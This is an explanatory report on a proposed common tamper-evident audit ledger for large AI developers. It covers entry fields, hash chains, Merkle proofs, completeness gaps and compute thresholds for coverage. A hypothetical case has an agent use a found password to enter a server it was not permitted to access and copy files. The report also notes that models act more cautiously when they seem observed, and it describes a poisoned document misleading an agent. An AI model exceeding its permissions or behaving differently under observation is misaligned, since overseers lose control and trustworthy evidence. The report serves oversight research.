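# A common audit ledger for large AI developers and a shared office to check it

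## What an audit ledger for AI developers is and why a common one is proposed

An audit ledger is a fixed-format record of the events at an AI developer that an outside auditor needs to check. It is append-only, meaning that staff can add entries but cannot change or delete earlier ones. Each entry describes one event, such as the start of a training run, an action by an AI agent, a manager's approval, a safety test or an incident. If every large developer kept its ledger in the same format, one shared auditing office could sample entries from all of them and check those entries against other evidence.

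As of December 2026, no common ledger standard or shared office to check it appears to be in force anywhere, and there is no single agreed design. The ledger described here combines separate proposals for AI, such as outside audits and tamper-evident logs, with record-keeping and inspection practices from other industries, chiefly finance and aviation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the auditing side. It proposes that outsiders with deep access to non-public information should check the safety and security claims of leading AI companies. The single office described here departs from that paper's plan, which is for a market of private auditors under public supervision.

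### The terms

A training run is the computation in which a developer uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights. An AI agent is a model that can use software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. Internal deployment is the use of a model within the company that developed it, for instance to write code or run experiments. It can begin long before a public release, and some models are never released, so outsiders may not know that a risky system is in use.

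Brundage and colleagues call a system "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. A frontier developer is a company that trains such systems from scratch or significantly extends their abilities. Companies that only build products on someone else's model are not frontier developers. Under the ledger scheme, a "covered developer" is instead one that uses more than a threshold amount of computation.

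### One event, from action to finding

In a hypothetical case, a developer assigns an agent to repair internal software. The agent needs a file from a server it isn't permitted to access, finds a password in a configuration file and logs in. Monitoring software flags the login, and an engineer cancels the password the same afternoon.

The developer now has to write an entry recording which model acted, when it acted, what permissions it had, what it did, who reviewed the event and what they decided. Software attaches a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, so that any later edit is detectable. The agent's full transcript stays on the developer's machines.

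Some months later the office draws this entry in a random sample, and an examiner asks for the evidence behind it: the transcript, the server's own login record and the engineer's messages. The evidence may all match the entry. If the entry lists one file but the login record shows that the agent copied forty, the examiner has found a misstatement.

The examiner also works in the other direction, picking a login from the server's records and looking for the matching ledger entry. Sampling the ledger cannot turn up an event that the developer never recorded. Checking for completeness, meaning that the ledger contains every event it should, therefore requires evidence from outside the ledger.

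Under the procedure that Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits in general, the company first gets a chance to correct factual errors in the auditor's finding, but not to soften the conclusion. The full report then goes to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. If the company refuses to hand over evidence without a good reason, the auditor draws an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do. Whether the company is then fined or only has to answer to its board depends on the office's legal powers.

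### Testing a model, auditing a company, inspecting its records

The invented case also illustrates the difference between three activities that people often confuse. Testing the model involves giving it tasks and measuring how often it misuses a password. Inspecting the records involves checking whether the developer truthfully recorded what happened on the afternoon the model misused one. An audit includes both and also examines the organisation's activities, technology and claims as a whole, so an auditor would want to know why a working password was in a configuration file.

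Tests alone can mislead in ways that records help to correct. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for mistaking a correct finding about one part of a company for a finding about the whole. A developer typically runs many versions of its models at once, so an evaluator may give the public version a clean result without examining an internal one that has wider permissions. The developer may also loosen a filter or add a tool a few days after the test. Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

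Models may also behave differently under observation. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an August experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, whose researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who the model appeared to be talking to. When that person seemed to work at an AI company, the answers tended to be more cautious. The effects were small on average, but they are some reason to look at what models did in ordinary work, which a ledger would record. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that sampling AI interactions does not help anyone anticipate problems that have not yet happened. He was speaking of sampling in general, but the same limit applies to a ledger, so it can't replace testing.

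### Why a common format

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that any paying customer has. The few with more access worked under private contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. Access has since widened at some companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations see some internal models, source code and monitoring systems. But each organisation has its own assignment, and readers will have no obvious way to compare the results with those from Google or Anthropic.

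The main argument for a shared format is that it lets people compare developers. Suppose one developer logs an incident only when an agent breaks into something, and another logs every blocked attempt. The second will look far more dangerous, although it may simply be more careful. A common definition of what goes into the ledger removes the incentive to log fewer incidents. It would also let an office notice when the same fault appears at several companies. Brundage and colleagues think such faults are very hard to see before a failure unless someone assesses the companies on a shared basis.

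Few people have the expertise to audit AI developers, which is also a reason for a common format. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match the development team's role for role. If each developer keeps records in its own way, examiners must spend part of every visit learning where things are. With one format, the same team could move between companies and reuse its software. This is an inference from how record formats work elsewhere, and nobody has measured the saving for AI.

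Finally, such records can help when a developer and a regulator disagree after an accident about who knew what and when. Entries made at the time, which nobody could quietly revise, are better evidence than documents that a company's lawyers collect a year later. The entries can also help the developer. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to give careful companies evidence of reasonable care, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that audited safety processes would help courts distinguish recklessness from a true accident.

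Partial participation is a reason to pass a law, although none of the arguments above requires one. A developer that pays for honest records while its rivals do not is at a disadvantage, and the public remains exposed to whichever company is weakest.

### What records each level of assurance needs

The more an auditor wants to conclude from the records, the better they must be. Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lowest level, an auditor relies mostly on what the company says about itself, and at the highest, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to deceive them.

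| Level | Length | Records the auditor needs | What can still escape | Readiness, estimated January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Written statements by the company, attestations about training, a little internal material on one system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, records of how the company allocates computing power, decision records, past incidents | Faults outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
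| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs and accounts of computing use, with cryptographic proof of where they came from; internal messages about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the whole infrastructure, plus checks on the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised chip supply | Possibly late 2027 |

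The paper bases the two later dates on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. It describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier.

The ledger would make little difference at AAL-1, where the auditor takes the company's word for most things. It would matter most in the step from AAL-2 to AAL-3. An auditor at AAL-2 sees samples of logs but has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively lying. Picking entries at random from an append-only ledger would largely remove the need to assume that the samples are representative, at least for what is in the ledger. The auditor would still have to assume that the company is not lying, because it could leave a training run out altogether,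 and catching that takes a separate account of where its computing power went. This is why the paper lists compute accounting alongside random sampling of logs as a safeguard against selective disclosure.

### The objections

An audit ledger could expose developers' secrets, because logs can reveal training methods, customers' data and security weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that information may leak between rivals when several companies share an auditor. That risk would be greatest in an office that served every covered developer, which would also be an obvious target for theft. The usual remedies are to inspect sensitive material on the developer's premises or to split the work so that no examiner sees everything. These would probably reduce the risk to roughly what companies already accept from financial auditors and from penetration testers, whom they hire to attack their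 own networks. A single office would also concentrate power over AI oversight in one institution, and Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditing partly to avoid this.

Cost is the weaker objection for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Those estimates are for audit engagements, but the larger burden may well be the engineering work of getting every training cluster and internal agent to write entries in the required form. There seems to be no public estimate of that.

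The objection that paperwork can pass for safety is harder to answer. Chiodo told Krywko that handing an auditor a million documents has the same effect as handing over none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. A fixed format and a modest random sample deal with the volume of documents, but not with auditors' need for access to people. A developer could keep accurate records of reckless work. Finding no errors in the ledger would show that the records were accurate, but judging whether the developer's decisions were sound would require an audit of the company, including interviews with its staff.

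### The position at the end of 2026

In September 2026 there was still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves, as Krywko noted. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The accord came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

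- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for unintended access to technical systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

The architecture is close to what a ledger would need, with people inside the company to keep the records and someone outside to check them. But the accord is voluntary. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, it carries no penalties, names no supervising agency, and does not address auditors' qualifications, testing methods or the publication of results. It also does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the four layers includes a format for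 records, so each company can decide what its auditor will have to read. Companies that did not sign, including any that have yet to reach the frontier, have made no commitment.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and those meetings could in principle produce a shared record format. After a White House meeting on 3 December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. If they keep to those dates, the auditors will start work before anyone has settled on a common format for the records.

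Compulsory rules may also result from the work of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is working out how AI companies should report incidents and is considering making such reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to make its recommendations. Mandatory incident reports would cover only one of the kinds of event that belong in a ledger, and developers would still decide what counted as an incident unless the rules defined it.

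## What a ledger entry contains and how tampering is detected

A common standard would have to define an incident, and it would have to do the same for every other event that developers must record. Six types of event would cover most of what an outside auditor needs to check:

- the start of a training run, or a change to one, for instance when the developer adds computing power or replaces part of the training data;
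- an action by an AI agent that has an effect outside its own workspace, such as logging in to a server, sending a message or altering a database;
- an approval, in which a named person permits a training run, a deployment or an exception to a safety rule;
- the result of a safety test, whether or not the model passed;
- an incident, together with the response to it;
- a correction, which points to an earlier entry and supplies the right facts but leaves that entry in place.

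*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) comes closest to this list, though no published format matches it exactly. It proposes a single record that runs from training through testing and deployment to incidents, and it gives human decisions their own entries. The paper argues that developers' existing experiment-tracking software keeps the technical details but often omits who approved a change and why.

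Agent actions need the most care, because an agent can do damage before anyone reads the log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format for AI agents, requires two entries for each action that changes anything outside the agent, if EU law classes the system as high-risk. The software must record the decision to allow the action before the agent acts, and the result afterwards. The first entry is evidence that somebody or something checked the action beforehand. If a permission has no matching result, an examiner can ask what happened.

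### The fields of an entry

Nine fields are enough for a basic entry. The table shows them filled in for the repair agent that found a password and used it to enter a server without permission. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Field | Entry 1: approval | Entry 2: agent action | Entry 3: incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Time | 09:02 | 14:10 | 14:35 |
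| Actor | Head of the tools team | Repair agent | Engineer on call |
| Model version | M, version 7 | M, version 7 | M, version 7 |
| Authority | Company policy | Entry 1 | On-call duties |
| Action | Allowed the agent to work on servers A and B | Logged in to server C and copied 40 files | Cancelled the password |
| Result | Permission active | Login succeeded | Agent lost access |
| Link to evidence | Signed approval | Transcript; server C's login record | Alert; engineer's messages |
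| Previous hash | Starting value | a41c | 7e09 |
| *Hash of this entry* | *a41c* | *7e09* | *c35d* |

Entry 2 gives entry 1 as its authority, and entry 1 covers only servers A and B. An examiner can therefore see from the ledger alone that the agent exceeded its permission. Without the authority field, nobody could establish this, no matter how many entries the developer kept. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if the relevant records all lack a field that a rule depends on, they cannot show whether the system kept the rule or broke it.

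*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a more detailed set of fields, from a logging system for agents that was designed and tested for the paper. The system records the action the model proposed separately from the command that actually ran, along with which other agent, if any, delegated the task. The paper also calls for each approval to carry the approver's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, because a typed name would prove little. The system leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because model suppliers may forbid customers to log it. A developer that runs its own model has no such restriction, so it could keep the reasoning in the transcript behind the evidence link.

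Named fields also make a ledger easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated an attack in which a poisoned document misled an agent, then searched for the point at which a safety rule assessed the harmful command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search on the named field returned only the right event. The researchers had planted the failure and written the queries, so the advantage could well be smaller in a real investigation.

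A standard also has to specify how software writes out an entry before hashing it. Otherwise, two programs may write the same number as "1" and "1.0", or put the same fields in a different order, and produce different hashes for the same facts. Bindschaedler and colleagues and Sharif both solve this, but with different encodings, so the same event would have a different hash in each system. A shared office would want every developer to use the same encoding.

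### How a chain of hashes exposes an edit

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint. The same data always produces the same fingerprint, and changing the data even slightly produces an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share a fingerprint.

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers both the entry's own contents and the hash before it:

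h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i−1))

Here H is the hash function and h_i is the hash of entry number i. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses an agreed starting value. For the three entries in the table, this gives:

- h_1 = H(entry 1, starting value) = a41c
- h_2 = H(entry 2, a41c) = 7e09
- h_3 = H(entry 3, 7e09) = c35d

Suppose a month later someone at the developer changes "40 files" in entry 2 to "1 file". When the examiner's software recomputes the hash of entry 2, it gets 19b2 instead of 7e09, and the check fails. If the forger overwrites the stored hash with 19b2, the check fails at entry 3, which still has 7e09 as its previous hash. Correcting entry 3 changes its own hash from c35d to, say, e6f0, which breaks the link to whatever follows. Deleting entry 2 would also be detected, because entry 3 would then point to a hash that belongs to no entry.

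The final hash therefore fixes the content and order of everything before it. Kao (2026) formally proves in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that two different sequences of entries can end in the same hash only if someone has found two different inputs with the same hash.

The hash chain does not expose tampering with the last entry, because no later entry holds its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed the tampering at nine positions, but not at the final event.

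### Checking one entry without reading the rest

To check an entry against the end of a chain, an examiner has to recompute every hash in between. This is wasteful if the office wants to see one entry in a million, and the developer must also hand over all the later entries. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, avoids both problems.

Say the developer adds a fourth entry, correcting the time in entry 3. The software hashes each of the four entries to get L1 to L4, then hashes those in pairs, and then hashes the two results to get a single value called the root:

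```
                 Root = H(A, B)
                /              \
       A = H(L1, L2)       B = H(L3, L4)
         /      \            /      \
       L1        L2        L3        L4
        |         |         |         |
     entry 1   entry 2   entry 3   entry 4
```

To prove that entry 2 is in the tree, the developer gives the examiner the entry itself and two hashes, L1 and B. The examiner takes three steps:

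1. Hash entry 2 to get L2.
2. Combine L1 and L2 to get A.
3. Combine A and B to get the root, and compare it with the root already on file.

If the two roots match, entry 2 was in the tree in exactly this form. If someone had changed the entry to say one file instead of 40, L2 would be different, and so would A and the root. The examiner has learned nothing about the contents of entries 1, 3 and 4 except some hashes.

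This is called an inclusion proof. It stays short as the ledger grows because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. A tree with four entries needs two hashes, and one with 2^20 entries (about 1.05 million) needs 20. Each SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the larger proof is 640 bytes.

### Why outsiders have to hold the roots

These checks depend on the examiner already having a root on file, as in this example. If the developer holds the only copy, it can change entry 2, recompute every later hash and build a new tree, and the false ledger will pass. This would not take long, since Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on one Apple computer.

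The remedy is for the developer to sign each new root and deposit it with outsiders at fixed times, perhaps every hour. If the developer later rewrites entry 2, the new tree will have a different root from the one the outsiders hold. The signature stops the developer from claiming that the office made up the old root. The office must already have the developer's public key, which it uses to check the signatures, because otherwise a forger could send a false key along with a false root.

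At least two independent bodies should hold the roots. Otherwise a developer could keep two internally valid ledgers and show one to the office and the other to a court. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, comparison with roots held outside the developer detected every such fork, while the chain and the tree detected none. Their design also incorporates each root into the next, so a missing batch shows up as a gap.

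They deposit the roots on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls. At one root per 100 events, they put the cost for 100,000 events at $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. But they concede that a blockchain is worth its cost only if the parties haven't agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Developers bound by a common standard would have agreed to trust the office, or the law would have required them to use it. An ordinary append-only log run by the office and copied by a second body should then be enough. Browsers already rely on similar public logs of website certificates.

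Deposited roots don't protect entries added since the last deposit, which a developer can still rewrite. At one event per second and one root per 1,000 events, that is up to about 17 minutes of history. A developer might also delay a deposit while it altered entries, so the office would need to treat a late root as a finding in itself.

A root also can't show that an entry is true. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that nobody can trust the entries a recording machine writes after an attacker takes control of it. They had an intruder in mind, but a developer that runs its own recorder has that control from the first day. An outside deposit can stop the developer from changing entries later, but not from writing false ones in the first place.

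### Proving an entry without revealing trade secrets

The office can check a ledger without reading most of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues store each event in two parts. A short record holds the event's number, the time, the name of the tool and a hash of the full content, which is encrypted and stored elsewhere. Only the short records go into the chain and the tree. With a short record and an inclusion proof, a developer can show that an entry existed by a certain time and has not changed since, without revealing its content.

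When an examiner draws an entry for inspection, the developer hands over the key to that entry alone. The examiner decrypts the content, checks that its hash matches the one in the short record, and follows the inclusion proof up to the deposited root. Someone with the keys to three entries out of a thousand can't work out the other 997. However, the software derives all the keys in a batch from one batch key, so the scheme protects secrets only as long as the office asks for single entries. A regulator or court with the power to demand the batch key could read the whole batch.

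Some information leaks even without a key. As Beshane points out, a hash doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess. If a test result can only be "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The usual fix is to add a long random number before hashing and reveal it only to the examiner. The size of a record can also reveal roughly how long a transcript is, so Kao proposes evidence items of a fixed size. In the Flight Recorder design, the time and the tool's name remain readable, so a rival who got hold of the short records might learn when a large training run began. The office would therefore have to keep even the short records confidential.

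Privacy law can require a company to erase personal data from a record that nobody is supposed to alter. Sharif bars raw inputs and outputs from entries and allows only their hashes. If a company must delete an entry anyway, it leaves a "tombstone" with the original identifier, time and hash, plus the reason for the deletion, so that the rest of the chain still verifies. A developer could abuse this to remove an awkward entry, but the tombstone would remain visible, and an examiner could ask why one team had so many of them.

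The developer also has to keep the evidence, because if a transcript is lost, its hash proves it existed but can't restore it. Sharif recommends keeping entries for high-risk systems for at least 12 months. That may be too short for a ledger meant partly for investigating accidents, which can come to light years later.

### How the published designs compare

Together, the published designs contain most of the parts of a ledger for AI developers, but none is complete. The table also includes *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a proposal concerning agents that act for a user across several companies' systems.

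| Design | What it records | Protection against rewriting | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | A model's whole life, including approvals and exceptions to rules | Hash chain; signatures and outside timestamps optional | Small open-source program; no measurements of its cost |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Agent actions, in eight fields | Hash chain, Merkle trees and roots on a public blockchain | Prototype, tested mostly on simulated work |
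| Sharif | Agent actions, in twelve compulsory fields | Hash chain; signatures and outside timestamps optional | Individual Internet-Draft, August 2026 |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Conversations, actions, delegations and changes of permission | Receipts from an append-only log that a separate party can run | Individual Internet-Draft, May 2026 |

Only Ojewale and colleagues cover training runs and managers' decisions, so a ledger for developers would have to start from their event types. They also suggest a short common core of fields that each sector could extend with a "profile" of extra rules, such as requiring a recorded approval before any deployment. A profile for large AI developers would fit this scheme well. The Flight Recorder is the better model for the Merkle trees and the outside deposits, because its designers tested what each layer detects.

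The two Internet-Drafts add that an agent shouldn't be the only one recording what it does. Kuehlewind and Birkholz have the user's software, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records, linked by a common reference number. Sharif lets an agent write its own records if no outside authority has vouched for its identity, but recommends a separate recorder once an authority has.

Neither draft is an adopted standard. An Internet-Draft is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It expires within six months unless a new version replaces it, and the IETF tells readers to cite it only as "work in progress". Individuals wrote both drafts. Sharif hopes to put the August draft on the standards track. The draft by Kuehlewind and Birkholz is meant only to inform, and carried an expiry date of 19 November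 2026. A law that required developers to follow either draft would rely on a text that no standards body has approved.

Keeping such a ledger seems to take little computing time or storage. The full Flight Recorder takes about 48 microseconds for a typical event and writes 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. At that rate a million entries would fill about half a gigabyte, before counting transcripts and other evidence. These figures come from simulated work on one machine, although a replay of 38 events from real programming tasks showed the same pattern. Nian and colleagues report a longer delay of 8.3 milliseconds, but their system also checks each action against a policy before letting it run. Either delay would be negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a model's answer.

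### What the hashes cannot show

The main weakness of every design here is that the ledger may be incomplete. Hashes protect only what the developer recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals. In their design, an action that bypasses the recording software doesn't appear in the ledger, and the ledger remains valid. Nian and colleagues note that a gap in the record may mean that a step never happened or that nobody recorded it, and that the record may not show which.

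Entries can go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a ledger kept as a text file, to which software adds a line for each decision about an agent's action and each action it carries out. When the software handled actions one at a time, every step reached the file. When two programs wrote to it at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning. The loss rose to 21.93% with four programs and 31.32% with eight, and 12 lines were damaged. The software that reads the file silently skipped damaged lines, so nobody would have noticed them without a separate check.

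Jing then made each program lock the file, write its record in one go and wait until the record was on disk. In five repetitions with one, two, four and eight programs, no records went missing, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. The percentages don't transfer to a frontier developer. They come from a single-author preprint that used one Windows computer and a simple text file, and the main text doesn't give the number of records per run. A database built for many simultaneous writers should do far better. But the experiment shows that a ledger can lose almost a third of its records while appearing to work. A hash chain would catch only some of these losses, because a record that vanishes before a later entry has used its hash leaves no broken link.

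Crashes can also destroy entries. Software usually holds new data in memory for a moment before saving it to disk, and a power failure in that moment erases it. Beshane measured how much closing this gap slows a system down. The test system handled about 27,193 requests per second when it held records in memory first, and about 242 when it forced each record to disk before answering. The typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. These results again come from one researcher with one machine. Still, 242 records per second is about 21 million a day, and a developer could run many such ledgers side by side and join their roots in one tree. A standard could therefore reasonably require developers to save the record of every approval, training run and outside action to disk before the work goes ahead.

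Deliberate omission is much harder to prevent. Numbering the entries helps a little, because a deleted entry leaves a gap in the sequence, but it can't reveal an event that was never numbered. Signed receipts help more. In Beshane's system, whoever sends a request gets a receipt for its record and can later demand to see that record, although this helps only if the receipt holder is independent of the developer. The most ambitious idea is to force every agent action through a gateway on secure hardware, which can prove to an outsider that it is running the published recording software unaltered. Bindschaedler and colleagues think this would make bypassing the recorder harder but not impossible, and they leave it to future work.

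These measures cover only actions that pass through a checkpoint. If a developer started a training run on machines with no recorder, its ledger would still pass verification, and only outside records, such as a cloud provider's bills, could reveal the run.

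## Which developers are covered: measuring compute against a threshold

A law requiring the ledger would have to say which developers must keep one. Most rules for frontier AI already determine which developers they cover by how much computation, or compute, a developer uses to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies.

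*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives several reasons for basing thresholds on compute. More compute has generally produced more capable models. A developer can estimate how much it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders can check the amount against hardware records without learning how the model works. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small companies. An earlier paper with the same main title (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would then be examined more closely, and the results would determine which precautions the developer must take. A duty to keep records suits a first filter because it doesn't presume that the model is dangerous.

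### The thresholds in current laws and proposals

The European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents.

The usual American threshold is ten times higher. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer of such a model has heavier duties, including a yearly outside audit, if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's and New York's laws use the same two figures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI),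 an advocacy group, wants a federal rule that tests training spending instead of revenue. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

The compute threshold affects how much work a shared office would have. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of developers should grow more slowly, since each can train several models.

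In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 and that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although it has the power to do so. Erben and colleagues had recommended 10^26, so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. 10^26 also looks like the better starting point for a full ledger, because keeping one takes more work than notifying a regulator.

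### Counting one training run in two ways

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens. The parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text that it reads. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and "active" refers to those. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the AI Act, gives a common approximation:

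compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to improve it. The guidelines give the formula for models that use every parameter for every token. For other models, the usual practice is to count only the active parameters. The result is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

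That is the compute for pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. The developer then uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the model's parameters based on how well the attempts went. The total is 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP.

Someone who knew nothing about the model could reach the same total from the hardware. The developer used 36,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so on average these ran at 40% of their peak rate:

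36,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 = 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP

Whether a 10^26 threshold covers this developer depends on whether reinforcement learning compute counts. The total is 12% above the threshold with it and 28% below without it. SB 315 explicitly includes reinforcement learning, so this would be a frontier model in Illinois. Both totals are far above the EU's threshold.

A law also has to specify which parts of reinforcement learning count, because generating a model's attempts at a task can take far more compute than training on them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on it took about 10^11 FLOP. A rule that counted only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. They would count both, because the moves depended on the model's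 state when it generated them and had little value for training any other model.

The two methods agree in this example because the numbers were chosen to match. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of real estimates and found that the methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They would require developers to report both figures and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). If the model-side count were 8 × 10^25 and the hardware count 1.12 × 10^26, the mean would be about 9.5 × 10^25, and the developer would not be covered.

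The Commission lets developers choose their method and accepts an error of up to 30%, which is a wide margin for a developer near the threshold. In the example, running the chips at 35% of their peak rate instead of 40% would reduce the total to 9.8 × 10^25, just below the threshold. A law could allow for this by covering every developer whose estimate is within the permitted error of the threshold. With a 30% margin, coverage would begin at about 7.7 × 10^25.

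The duty to keep a ledger must also begin before the developer crosses the threshold. At a steady rate, the run in the example would pass 10^26 FLOP on day 81 of 90, so a ledger that started then would miss most of the training. ARI's proposal avoids this by including models whose training is "intended to use" that much compute. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that it will exceed a threshold.

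### What belongs in the total

The rules differ most over how much of a project's compute to count. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an association of large AI companies, recommends counting the compute that went into the finished model, but not discarded versions and branches. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute spent on the project.

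The difference can decide whether a developer is covered. Suppose the developer in the example had spent only 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, for a total of 8.2 × 10^25. Suppose it also spent 10^25 generating training data that it kept private, and 1.2 × 10^25 on versions it abandoned. The table applies three sets of counting rules to this project.

| Compute | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | *Practical Principles* |
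|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning: 8.2 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data: 1.0 × 10^25 | Not addressed | Counts | Counts |
| Abandoned versions: 1.2 × 10^25 | Leaves out | Leaves out | Counts |
| **Total** | 8.2 × 10^25, or 9.2 × 10^25 with the data | 9.2 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 |

Only the last total exceeds 10^26. The Forum's approach makes sense for deciding which models to test, because nobody will use an abandoned model. It makes less sense for a ledger, because an agent can cause an incident during a run that the developer later abandons, and because the developer alone decides which runs to call abandoned.

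**Synthetic data** is training material that a model generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. It exempts data that anyone can obtain, since a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. A developer near the threshold could perhaps exploit this exemption by publishing its synthetic data. The amounts can be large. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research organisation Epoch AI and policy staff from Google DeepMind, puts synthetic data at about 25% of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which it describes as a relatively extreme case.

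**Distillation** trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The Commission doesn't count the teacher's training compute, which *Practical Principles* treats as a loophole. But if that compute counted in full, a small model for a phone could count as a frontier model. The choice matters less if the ledger binds companies, since a developer that trained a large teacher is already covered, but the loophole remains for a company that distils somebody else's model.

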